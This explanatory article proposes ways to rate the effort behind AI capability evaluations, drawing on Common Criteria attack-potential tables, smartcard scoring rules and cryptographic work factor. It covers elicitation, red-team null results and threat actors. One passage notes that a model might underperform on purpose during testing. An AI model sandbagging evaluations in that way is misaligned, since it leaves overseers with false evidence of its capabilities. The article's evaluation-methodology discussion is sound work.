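# Scoring AI capability elicitation effort with Common Criteria attack potential and cryptographic work factor

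## What an effort rating measures and why AI evaluations need one

An effort rating is an estimate of how much work someone must do to make a system fail or to draw out a capability it does not show in ordinary use. Security engineers have made such estimates for decades. Laboratories that test bank cards rate each attack they find by factors such as the time and skill it takes, and cryptographers rate a cipher by the amount of computation needed to break it. People who test AI models face a similar problem but have no standard way to estimate effort.

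AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and use the results to decide how to release a model and what protections it needs. A success is easy to interpret because the model has visibly done the task. A null result, where the attack failed or the capability did not appear, is harder to interpret because it can follow very different amounts of effort. One evaluator may get a null result after an afternoon of typing prompts, while a team of specialists may get one after three months of building tools and retraining the model. If both report only that "the model could not do it", a reader cannot tell how much effort went into either test.

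### Why a null result depends on effort

Capability elicitation is the work people do after a model has been trained to get the best performance it can give. They may write better prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, or build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps. They may also sample many answers and keep the best one, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples chosen for the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, has nearly the same definition but adds that the measurement should be at a level relevant to the purpose of the evaluation. So there is no single right amount of elicitation. Evaluators can also go too far,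 tuning prompts so closely to the test questions that the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

The gains can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Another team then built a new scaffold, Project Naptime, and the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The original 5% score had greatly understated what the model could do.

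That example is from 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that newer models gain more than older ones from one kind of effort, computing time during the test. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested could finish "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported a null result caused by the budget. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, the best models had an estimated 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours when the budget was 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when it was 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the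 average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only around $10, but the total cost grows because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and many repeats. More compute does not help on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's laboratory, argues that failing to find a capability is informative to the extent that the same procedure would probably have found it in a dangerous model and probably not in a safe one. Suppose an evaluator sends 520 fixed prompts and gets no harmful answer. If the choice is between a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and one that does so half as often, this result multiplies the odds of the worse model by only 0.77. But if a skilled campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a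 dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign, but the argument does not depend on the exact values. An effort rating is therefore a stand-in for the probability that the evaluation would have uncovered the capability, which evaluators cannot observe directly. Hours and dollars matter only through that probability, and a month of resending weak prompts may add very little to it.

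### Spent, required and assumed effort

"Effort" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. Spent effort is what the evaluators put into an evaluation. Required effort is the least effort known to achieve the result, whoever makes it. Assumed effort is what the attacker or user of concern could put in. These names are not standard in the field, although the ideas are.

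Spent, required and assumed effort can differ, as an invented example shows. A company wants to know whether its new model can write a working attack on a common type of web server. Two engineers try for three days, use $500 of computing and fail, so the spent effort is six person-days and $500. Four months later, an independent researcher gets the same model to write the attack after ten days of work on a scaffold and $2,000 of computing. This is the required effort, because nobody knows a way that takes less work or money. The company worries mostly about a criminal group with one good programmer, two months and $20,000, so it uses those resources as the assumed effort.

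The engineers reported their null result honestly, but it was of no use to the company. The company needed to know whether the criminal group could carry out the attack, and the group easily could. If the company had been worried only about amateurs with a free weekend, the conclusion it drew from the same six person-days would still have held after the researcher's discovery.

The null result shows only that the things the engineers tried did not work. It does not show that the required effort is more than six person-days, because someone with a better idea might have succeeded in two. There was no known figure for the required effort until the researcher succeeded, and that figure can only fall as long as the model stays the same. If the researcher publishes the scaffold, for example, the next person may need only an afternoon.

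This is the practical side of a more general claim by Barnett and Thiergart, who argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. They make an exception for misuse by people, where evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. In the terms used here, spent effort has to match or exceed assumed effort, and it has to be effort of a kind that works. Evaluators can gain an advantage from access that outsiders lack, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. This probably lets them outdo amateurs, but it is much less clear whether they can outdo a state's intelligence service, partly because the abilities of such services are secret.

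Some organisations already reason along these lines. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for work in which a red team, a group of testers playing the adversary, stands in for the user of concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' published safety policies, quotes one policy under which the developer should extrapolate its elicitation resources to those of the relevant threat actors. The assessors gave that part of the policy 75% and wanted more detail on the resources the developer assumes those actors have. Their complaint seems right, because a promise to match an attacker's effort is hard to check unless someone has specified that effort.

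The elicitation guidelines from the evaluation organisation METR (2024) focus on required effort. They aim to estimate the capability that someone could reach with a plausible amount of further work, without making the evaluators do all of that work. Evaluators first do some basic elicitation and then sort the remaining failures. If a run failed because of a bug or a refusal that a little fine-tuning would remove, they fix the problem or count the run as a success. If the model reasoned wrongly about a hard technical point and they see no fix, they count the run as a failure, provided they have tried in good faith to remove such failures on a separate set of practice tasks. At the end they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR said it had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its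 recommendations as reasoned guesses. The second team's check is still a good idea, because it comes closest to directly testing whether the required effort is lower than the evaluators believe.

An effort rating works best when the danger is a person using a model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that what counts as adequate elicitation depends on the threat. If the threat is a model acting harmfully on its own, there is no human attacker whose time and budget evaluators could specify, and they would have to come close to the true limit of what the model can do. The model might also underperform on purpose during the test. It is hard to see what assumed effort would mean for this kind of threat, so an effort rating is much less useful.

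### What the AI Security Institute asks of evaluators

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the institute's own rules for this work, which a team there spent two months standardising into a checklist. Part of the checklist is ordinary scientific practice: set a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a small pilot study, and keep test questions out of the material used for tuning. Researchers also report in a common format and write up what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. As a matter of craft, evaluators should detect and repair gross failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help before they conclude that the model cannot do a task. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the protocol as norms that are still changing.

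The protocol also connects elicitation with the people who might misuse a model. AISI notes that they differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in their access to computing power. This effectively describes assumed effort, though AISI does not call it that. An actor can be strong in one respect and weak in another, as when a trained chemist cannot build a scaffold or a good programmer does not notice that the model's chemistry is wrong. However, AISI's account of the protocol gives no scale for comparing the effort in one evaluation with the effort in another, or with that of a given kind of attacker.

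To show why elicitation matters, AISI states that research has found improvements comparable to using five to twenty times more training compute. It does not name the research, but the figure probably comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). They reviewed published techniques and estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement on a benchmark. The answer was more than five times for most techniques and more than twenty for some, which is not quite a range from five to twenty. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, and one technique, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, came out above 3,900 on instruction following but brought no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had limited confidence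 in each estimate. The figure is best read as a rough indication, from 2023, that one technique can greatly improve performance on the task it suits. Their finding on cost may matter more for assumed effort. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, so people who could never afford to train such a model can afford to improve one.

An effort rating has to be based on a record of what the evaluators did, and guidance on what to record has become fairly specific. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to note which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones, and to keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the reported score. AISI asks for the limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and notes that not everyone reports them yet. *Frontier Lag (2026)*,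 an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the capability is really a claim about a testing configuration. But a complete record can run to many pages, and it is still hard to compare with another. Security evaluators have had to condense such information into a rating, and they have two well-developed methods for this.

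### Two traditions of rating effort

The first comes from the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating and certifying the security of IT products. The developer submits a product and evidence about it to an accredited laboratory, as CC Users Forum's *What is the CC evaluation process?* explains. The laboratory examines the product and reports to a certification body, which oversees the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The developer usually pays for all this, according to TrustCB's *Terms and Definitions*, the glossary of one certification body, and may repair weaknesses during the evaluation. The European Union runs its own scheme on this basis, with certificates available since February 2025, according to ENISA's *EUCC*. When the laboratory finds an attack, it rates the attack potential, the effort needed to carry it out, by adding points for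 time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. The score estimates required effort, and the laboratory compares it with the strength of attacker that the product has to withstand, which is a form of assumed effort. Because a separate body issues the certificate, someone other than the laboratory has a reason to question the estimate.

The cryptographic work factor is a much narrower measure. It is the amount of computation that the best known attack on a cipher needs. A bicycle lock with four digits has a work factor of at most 10,000 tries, and less if a thief can feel the wheels click into place. With a cipher, an attacker can always try every possible key, so the number of keys sets the work factor until somebody finds a shortcut. The numbers are so large that cryptographers usually give the logarithm, in bits of security. The figure doesn't account for skill, patience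 or inside knowledge, so it is the same for a student and an intelligence agency, and it doesn't show whether either could carry out the computation. Because it is based on the best known attack, a work factor depends on the failure of everyone who has looked for a better one. That makes it a kind of null result too, and cryptographers trust it more when many capable people have searched in public for years.

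## Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

Laboratories calculate attack potential with a method from an annex to *CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria handbook for evaluators. A low point total is bad for the product under test, called the target of evaluation, because it means that many people could carry out the attack.

According to the handbook, the numbers are "not mathematically proven" and some types of technology need different ones. Evaluators use the general table unless a certification body prescribes its own, as happens with smartcards. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects several cross-references in the annex but does not change the points or ranges.

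### The five factors

Elapsed time covers everything from first noticing that a weakness may exist, through working out a method, to carrying out the attack.

| Time needed, up to | 1 day | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

The scale for elapsed time stops at 19 points, so an attack that takes seven months gets the same time score as one that takes ten years. The other four factors have named levels.

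| Factor | Level | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman | No particular expertise | 0 |
| | Proficient | Familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product | 3 |
| | Expert | Knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and the techniques for devising new attacks | 6 |
| | Multiple experts | Expert skill in different fields, for distinct steps of the attack | 8 |
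| Knowledge of the target | Public | Anyone can find it, for example on the internet | 0 |
| | Restricted | The developer shares it with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| | Sensitive | Only certain teams inside the developer have it | 7 |
| | Critical | Only a few individuals have it, under very tight control | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited | No risk of detection and no trouble getting enough samples | 0 |
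| | Easy | Less than a day of access and fewer than 10 samples | 1 |
| | Moderate | Less than a month of access and fewer than 100 samples | 4 |
| | Difficult | At least a month of access, or at least 100 samples | 10 |
| | None | Not enough opportunity to carry out the attack | No points (see below) |
| Equipment | Standard | Easy to get, such as a debugger or a simple attack script from the internet | 0 |
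| | Specialised | Obtainable without undue effort, such as power analysis tools or a more extensive attack program | 4 |
| | Bespoke | Specially made, restricted in distribution or very expensive | 7 |
| | Multiple bespoke | Different kinds of bespoke equipment for distinct steps | 9 |

Expertise is general skill, while knowledge of the target is specific to the product being attacked. Someone who has attacked routers for ten years has expertise, and someone who has seen this router's source code has knowledge of the target. If the developer has published the source code, that knowledge scores zero, however detailed it is.

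Window of opportunity measures how much access to the target an attack needs, which can be much less than the elapsed time. An attacker might copy an encrypted file from a machine in ten minutes and then work on it at home for two months. That attack scores 7 points for elapsed time but only 1 for window of opportunity. The number of samples matters mostly for hardware, because an attack that destroys the device may take many devices to get right.

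Some of the handbook's examples are out of date. It counts hundreds of PCs linked across the internet as specialised equipment, but anyone with a credit card can now rent that much computing power in minutes. An evaluator would have to decide whether it now counts as standard equipment. If it does, the score would be 4 points lower.

No factor directly measures money or the number of people. Very expensive equipment counts as bespoke, but spending on staff isn't scored. If the evaluator reads elapsed time as calendar time, as the name suggests, ten experts in one field who work for a month score the same as one expert who works for a month. Motivation earns no points either, although the Common Criteria define attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. This is because nobody can derive the probability of an attack from motivation except at the extremes, and the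 value of what the attacker is after is subjective. Motivation matters earlier, when the developer considers who might attack the product and how much they would be willing to invest.

Adding the points implies that attackers can trade one factor for another, and the handbook acknowledges that expertise or equipment may substitute for time. In the table, each additional month between one and four adds 3 points, the same as the difference between a proficient attacker and an expert. This exchange rate has no derivation, so it is best treated as a convention.

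Evaluators may also choose a value between two levels when a case falls near a boundary. The handbook's example is an attack that needs twenty samples, for which a value between 1 and 4 is acceptable. This avoids sudden jumps in the score but leaves more to the evaluator's judgement.

### From a total to a verdict

Before the evaluation, the developer states the product's intended AVA_VAN level in a document called the Security Target. AVA_VAN is the part of the standard on vulnerability analysis, and its levels run from 1 to 5. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 require the product to withstand an attacker with Basic attack potential. AVA_VAN.3 raises this to Enhanced-Basic, AVA_VAN.4 to Moderate and AVA_VAN.5 to High. The score of a successful attack then determines which of these levels the developer can still claim for the product.

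| Total points | Attack potential needed | AVA_VAN levels the product still meets | AVA_VAN levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None |

The names describe the attacker. A "High" result means that only an attacker with High attack potential could carry out the attack, which is fairly good news for the developer. The product still fails AVA_VAN.5, because that level requires it to withstand attackers with High attack potential. One successful attack in a failing range is enough to fail a product, however many others it resists.

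AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 have the same pass mark, so they differ only in how the evaluator searches for weaknesses. At level 1 the evaluator searches public information, and at level 2 also studies the developer's design documents. Each level above 2 requires a stronger product than the one before. From level 3 the search of public information extends to conference papers and university theses, and at levels 4 and 5 the evaluator must plan the analysis in advance and cover all the design evidence.

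Buyers more often see an evaluation assurance level (EAL), which is one of seven numbered packages of requirements. According to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board, EAL1 includes AVA_VAN.1, EAL2 and EAL3 include AVA_VAN.2, EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5.

### A worked score

Suppose an evaluator finds a way to install altered software on a network storage device. The work takes an expert three weeks. The expert needs an interface manual that the developer gives to its partners under a non-disclosure agreement, a few hours with one device, and an attack program written for the purpose. The example is invented, but the points come from the general table.

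| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks, so up to one month | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | Moderate | 18 |

The attack scores 18 points, so it requires an attacker with Moderate attack potential. The device passes at AVA_VAN.1, 2 and 3 and fails at AVA_VAN.4 and 5. The attack does not prevent certification if the developer has claimed EAL4, but it does at EAL5. When the device passes, the evaluator still records the flaw as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that the assumed attacker could not exploit.

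Changing one factor by one step shows how much depends on each judgement.

| Factor | One step easier | New total | One step harder | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two weeks | 16, Moderate | Up to two months | 21, High |
| Expertise | Proficient | 15, Moderate | Multiple experts | 20, High |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 15, Moderate | Sensitive | 22, High |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 17, Moderate | Moderate | 21, High |
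| Equipment | Standard | 14, Moderate | Bespoke | 21, High |

The attack's score of 18 is near the top of the Moderate range, so rating any one factor a step harder lifts the attack to High, and the device then passes at AVA_VAN.4. The verdict stays the same if any one factor is rated a step easier. A developer who wants AVA_VAN.4 therefore has good reason to argue that the work takes five weeks, or that the manual is sensitive rather than restricted, and two honest evaluators could disagree about either point.

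Attackers rarely lower just one factor, though. If the expert publishes the attack program, the equipment becomes standard and a proficient person may be able to run it. The total drops to 11, which is Enhanced-Basic, and the device fails at AVA_VAN.3 as well. If the program also cuts the time to an afternoon, the total is 7 and the device fails at every level.

IPA, the Japanese government agency for information technology, makes the same point with two examples in its guide to vulnerability assessment. In the first, an expert takes up to two weeks to adapt an attack tool from the internet. The attack scores 2 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 12, so a product passes at EAL1 to EAL3 and fails at EAL4. In the second, a proficient person succeeds within a day using an unmodified tool from the internet. That attack scores 3 in total, and the product fails at EAL1 and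 above. IPA based its guide on an earlier edition of the handbook, but the points it used have not changed. The guide assumes the worst case for the product when the description of an attack leaves out a factor, so access and knowledge score 0 in both examples.

A score applies only at a particular date. IPA warns evaluators against reusing their judgement from an earlier evaluation, because faster hardware and new tools reduce the attack potential needed. Under *Scheme Note 22* (2020) from CSEC, Sweden's certification body, if 30 days have passed between the vulnerability assessment and the final report, the evaluator should search the public databases again and consider any new vulnerability that applies.

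### Rules that a bare sum misses

Adding up the points is simple, but an evaluator can still easily get the wrong answer, probably most often by scoring the wrong attack. An attacker can often exploit the same weakness in several ways, and the product has to withstand all of them, so the one with the lowest score decides the verdict. IPA gives the example of an expert who can either reverse-engineer a product from public information over a long period or obtain secret information and finish quickly.

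In an invented example, the slow route takes five months and the fast route takes two weeks. Both need an expert, easy access and specialised equipment, but the fast route also needs sensitive information. The slow route scores 15 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 26, which is Beyond High. The fast route scores 2 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 4 = 20, which is High. An evaluator who considered only the slow route would pass the product at AVA_VAN.5, although the fast route makes it fail.

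The handbook's worked example shows how to turn a guessing attack into points. Users of a system choose a pass number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. The evaluator assumes the worst case, a four-digit number. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such numbers, and excluding the 14 runs leaves 5,026. On average an attacker has to try half of them, or 2,513. A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong attempt, but its counter resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five attempts every five minutes without triggering the lock. At 60 attempts an hour, the attack takes about 42 hours.

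A layman with standard equipment and no inside knowledge can carry out this attack. The Common Criteria give it a total of 1 and describe it as below Basic, but both statements seem to be errors. Under the general table, the attack scores 1 for time and 1 for easy access, so the total should be 2, and it can't be below Basic because that range begins at 0. The product fails at every level either way.

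The handbook's example can be extended. If the developer required six digits, there would be 151,190 possible numbers, and an attacker would need about 52 days at one terminal. The attack would score 7 points for time and 10 for difficult access, or 17 in all. But the lock applies only to the individual terminal, and the system has many unguarded terminals. Ten laymen at ten terminals could divide up the numbers and finish in about five days. Their attack would score 1 for time and 4 for moderate access, or 5 in all, because the table assigns no points for the number of attackers. The six-digit rule would then fail at every level too.

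If an attack needs several kinds of skill, the evaluator scores only the highest level of expertise, so three proficient people still score 3. The multiple-experts level applies only when separate steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. The evaluator also scores knowledge of the target by the highest level the attack needs. Equipment counts as bespoke if different steps need clearly different specialised test benches. These rules stop an evaluator from making a product look stronger by dividing an attack into many small requirements.

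The "None" level for window of opportunity overrides the total, because it means that the attack is not practical where the product will be used. An attack with a total of 3 could therefore leave the product's claim intact. In the handbook's example, a product changes its key every week and the attack takes two weeks. The level also applies if an attack would very probably destroy the device and the attacker can get only one, or if regular patrols would discover an intruder before the work was done.

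The patrol argument is a powerful exception, but it depends on a known environment. It does not help a product that attackers can reach over a network or one that might be installed anywhere. It also makes the score depend on the product's surroundings as well as the product. If a customer takes the device out of the guarded room, the attack becomes possible again, even though the device is the same.

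The basic model does not account for luck, so an evaluator may justify a different rating for an attack that depends on an unlikely event. The evaluator also judges whether weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination, because one can give access to another. The analysis excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms themselves, so the points do not measure how hard a cipher is to break.

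### Points for the attack, prose for the evaluator's work

Under the Common Criteria, the points measure the effort required to create the attack and demonstrate that it works on the product, including the effort to build any equipment the attacker has to make. The evaluator often estimates the score before testing, partly to decide whether a test is worthwhile. If the test succeeds, the evaluator recalculates the score from the work it took, as IPA's guide explains.

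The effort a laboratory spends on an attack is evidence of the effort the attack requires, but it can be lower or higher. Evaluators may recover a few bytes of a secret key, show how an attacker would get the rest, and estimate the remaining time without doing the work, so the score covers more effort than they spent. They may also spend months on ideas that lead nowhere, and the score of the successful attack excludes that work. A laboratory can have advantages that a real attacker lacks, such as open samples with some protections switched off, and smartcard evaluators have special rules for this.

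The evaluator sorts the attacks into successful and unsuccessful ones and compares only the successful ones with the ranges in the table. If none succeeds, the product passes without a score for how hard the laboratory tried. AI evaluators most need such a score when they get a null result.

The evaluator describes their own effort in a separate part of the evaluation report. The handbook divides an evaluation into numbered tasks called work units. In work unit AVA_VAN.1-9, the evaluator reports the penetration testing effort by outlining the approach, configuration, depth and results. The report typically lists the configurations tested, the interfaces attacked and the overall verdict. Work unit ATE_IND.2-11 has the same purpose for ordinary functional testing. Its somewhat fuller list includes how many interfaces the evaluator tested, why the evaluator chose them, and how many of the developer's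 tests the evaluator performed.

The stated aim is a "meaningful overview" that gives other evaluators and the certification body some insight into how much testing took place. Neither list mentions hours, staff or cost, though both are open-ended, so an evaluator could add them. On these points the lists are less specific than the record AISI wants from AI evaluators. The five factors and their points appear in another work unit, AVA_VAN.1-11, where the evaluator lists each vulnerability found. A reader of the report can see a score for each vulnerability but only a description of the search that found it.

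Evaluators take on the role of an attacker at the claimed level, and the Common Criteria do not expect them to test for attacks that need a higher attack potential. CSEC also asks evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities only from the next category up. At AVA_VAN.2, an evaluator reports weaknesses that need an Enhanced-Basic attacker but can leave out those that need a Moderate one. CSEC reasons that evaluators working at a low level will not usually recognise very difficult attacks. A certificate at AVA_VAN.2 therefore gives almost no information about resistance to Moderate attackers, and a buyer who worries about them should not be reassured by the absence of reported weaknesses.

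### Fixing the effort in advance

Under EN 17640, a European standard for fixed-time evaluation of IT products, the time available is set before the evaluation begins, and the laboratory must do as much useful testing as it can within that time. Under the Common Criteria, the claimed AVA_VAN level determines which attacker the evaluator imitates and how methodically the evaluator searches, but there is no fixed number of days. The general advice is only that testing effort should be in proportion to the effort spent on the rest of the evaluation.

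A fixed allowance makes null results easier to compare. If two laboratories each spend 25 days on similar products and find nothing, a reader knows that the products received about the same attention. The developer also knows roughly what the evaluation will cost. But the 25 days, like the two engineers' six person-days on the web server attack, are effort spent and do not show how much effort an attack would require.

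A fixed allowance is useful if the people who run the scheme base it on the assumed effort, because a null result is then evidence about whether an attack with that much effort would succeed. If they base it on what a developer is willing to pay, testing may stop just before the attack would have worked.

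## Adjusting the score for what the evaluation laboratory already had

A professional smartcard testing laboratory has advantages that a typical attacker lacks. Its staff may have broken a similar chip the year before, and the developer may lend it special cards with some protections switched off. But the laboratory has to stop after a few months, while a criminal group can continue. If evaluators scored their own work with the five factors and made no adjustment, the total would measure the laboratory's effort rather than an attacker's.

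The EU's rules for correcting this are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. For smartcards and similar devices, such as passport chips, its points table replaces the general one. Most of the text comes from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which draws on years of smartcard evaluations and on industry advice.

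Copies of version 2 from February 2025 carry an outdated notice that the document is not yet legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added version 2 to the list of documents that evaluators must follow. Version 2 applies to certifications that began on or after 29 December 2025, and those already under way may keep the earlier version. ENISA's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists version 2 as applicable and shows no later version.

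### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives an attack one set of points, but a smartcard attack gets two, one for identification and one for exploitation. Identification is the work of creating the attack and demonstrating it on the product. It produces a script, a step-by-step description of the attack. Exploitation is the work of repeating the attack on another card using that script, and the evaluator assumes a different person does it.

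ENISA separates the two because the people who rely on certificates need to know how much effort each takes. A bank with millions of cards can probably tolerate one card being broken in a laboratory, but it has a much bigger problem if somebody publishes a script that thousands of people can follow. The method assumes the worst case, in which the first attacker shares everything. ENISA notes that this assumption may be wrong when the attackers are rival criminal organisations that want to profit from the attack.

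| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Less than one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Less than one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Less than one month | 3 | 6 |
| | More than one month | 5 | 8 |
| | More than four months (special justification needed) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
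| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical (only teams with a strict need to know) | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (only a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to the target | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
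| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples or samples with known secrets | Public, or not required | 0 | Not allowed |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

Access to the target replaces window of opportunity. An attacker can buy a card and work on it at home for as long as necessary, so the number of cards matters more than the hours of access. Equipment is graded roughly by price, normally as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000, and bespoke above that. A high-end graphics card therefore counts as standard.

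Time, access and equipment score more points in exploitation than in identification at most levels. The numbers came from a group of industry experts, and ENISA does not derive them. One likely reason for the difference is that an attacker has to repeat exploitation for every card.

The example for the rest of the rules is an invented attack in which an expert uses a laser to make a card accept a wrong PIN. The work takes six weeks, destroys about 60 cards and needs a data sheet that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. With the script, a proficient person can repeat the attack in three days with a few cards and the same kind of laser.

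| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than one month | 5 | Less than one week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Access to the target | Fewer than 100 samples | 2 | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 17 | | 10 |

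Knowledge scores 0 in exploitation because the script already contains whatever the second attacker needs from the data sheet. The evaluator adds the two totals to get a score of 27 for the attack.

| Total points | The product resists attackers with this attack potential | AVA_VAN levels the product still meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | 1, 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | 1, 2, 3 |
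| 25–30 | Moderate | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The same label means different things in the two tables. In the general table above, "Moderate" describes the attacker who could carry out the attack, so a product with a Moderate result fails at AVA_VAN.4. In the smartcard table, "Moderate" describes the strongest attacker the product resists, so the card in the example passes at AVA_VAN.4. Readers comparing results from the two methods should use the AVA_VAN levels rather than the labels.

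ENISA adds the points because the two phases together make up the complete attack, but the total hides some of what scoring them separately was meant to show. Suppose one attack scores 21 for identification and 5 for exploitation, and another scores 12 and 14. Both total 26 and get the same rating. But once the scripts are public, a layman could repeat the first attack within a day using standard equipment, while the second might still require a proficient person, a specialised workstation and more than a month for each card. The bank should worry far more about the first attack, and it needs both subtotals to know that.

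In the most extreme case, identification reveals a master key that all the cards share. The method then normally gives exploitation no points, because the script can include the key. An attack with 17 points for identification would score 17 in total, and the card would fail at AVA_VAN.3.

Evaluators often estimate the exploitation points without repeating the whole attack. They must explain each value in their report, and the developer can challenge it before certification. If the laboratory and the developer cannot agree, the certification body decides.

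### Experience, old attacks and deadlines

An experienced laboratory may already have a procedure for the laser attack from its work on similar chips. A technician could follow it and finish in four days. If the evaluators scored the attack as the technician performed it, identification would get 2 points each for time and expertise instead of 5. The total would fall from 27 to 21, and the card would fail at AVA_VAN.4 because the laboratory already had the procedure.

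ENISA prevents this by requiring evaluators to separate what is available inside the laboratory from what is available outside it, and to rate the entire attack as if an outsider had carried it out. An outsider without the procedure would need an expert, because only experts are assumed to invent techniques or adapt them to a new target. A proficient attacker follows existing procedures and changes only the settings described in a manual. The score therefore stays at 27.

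The same reasoning applies to software. If a laboratory has written advanced analysis software that nobody can buy, the evaluator can count it as bespoke equipment or count the time and expertise needed to write it, but not both. The software adds no further points in exploitation.

The evaluator must rely heavily on judgement because an outsider's effort is hypothetical. The laboratory knows how long its own staff took to develop the procedure, but they may have been unusually skilled or slow. When an attack builds on an earlier evaluation, ENISA requires the evaluator to take time and expertise into account but says it can give no general guidance on how.

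Outsiders eventually learn old attacks too, so the credit for developing one expires. The certification body sets a date for each type of attack, and the other bodies in the EU scheme then adopt a common position. After that date, the time and expertise needed to develop the attack no longer earn points, and the Joint Interpretation Library calls the attack "mature".

If the laser attack became mature, and the developed procedure reduced the work to four days for a proficient person, the attack's score would fall from 27 to 21. The card would no longer meet AVA_VAN.4, even though it had not changed. This could affect a card already on the market, because the European Commission's regulation allows an unchanged product to be reassessed when the threat environment changes. If the product fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope.

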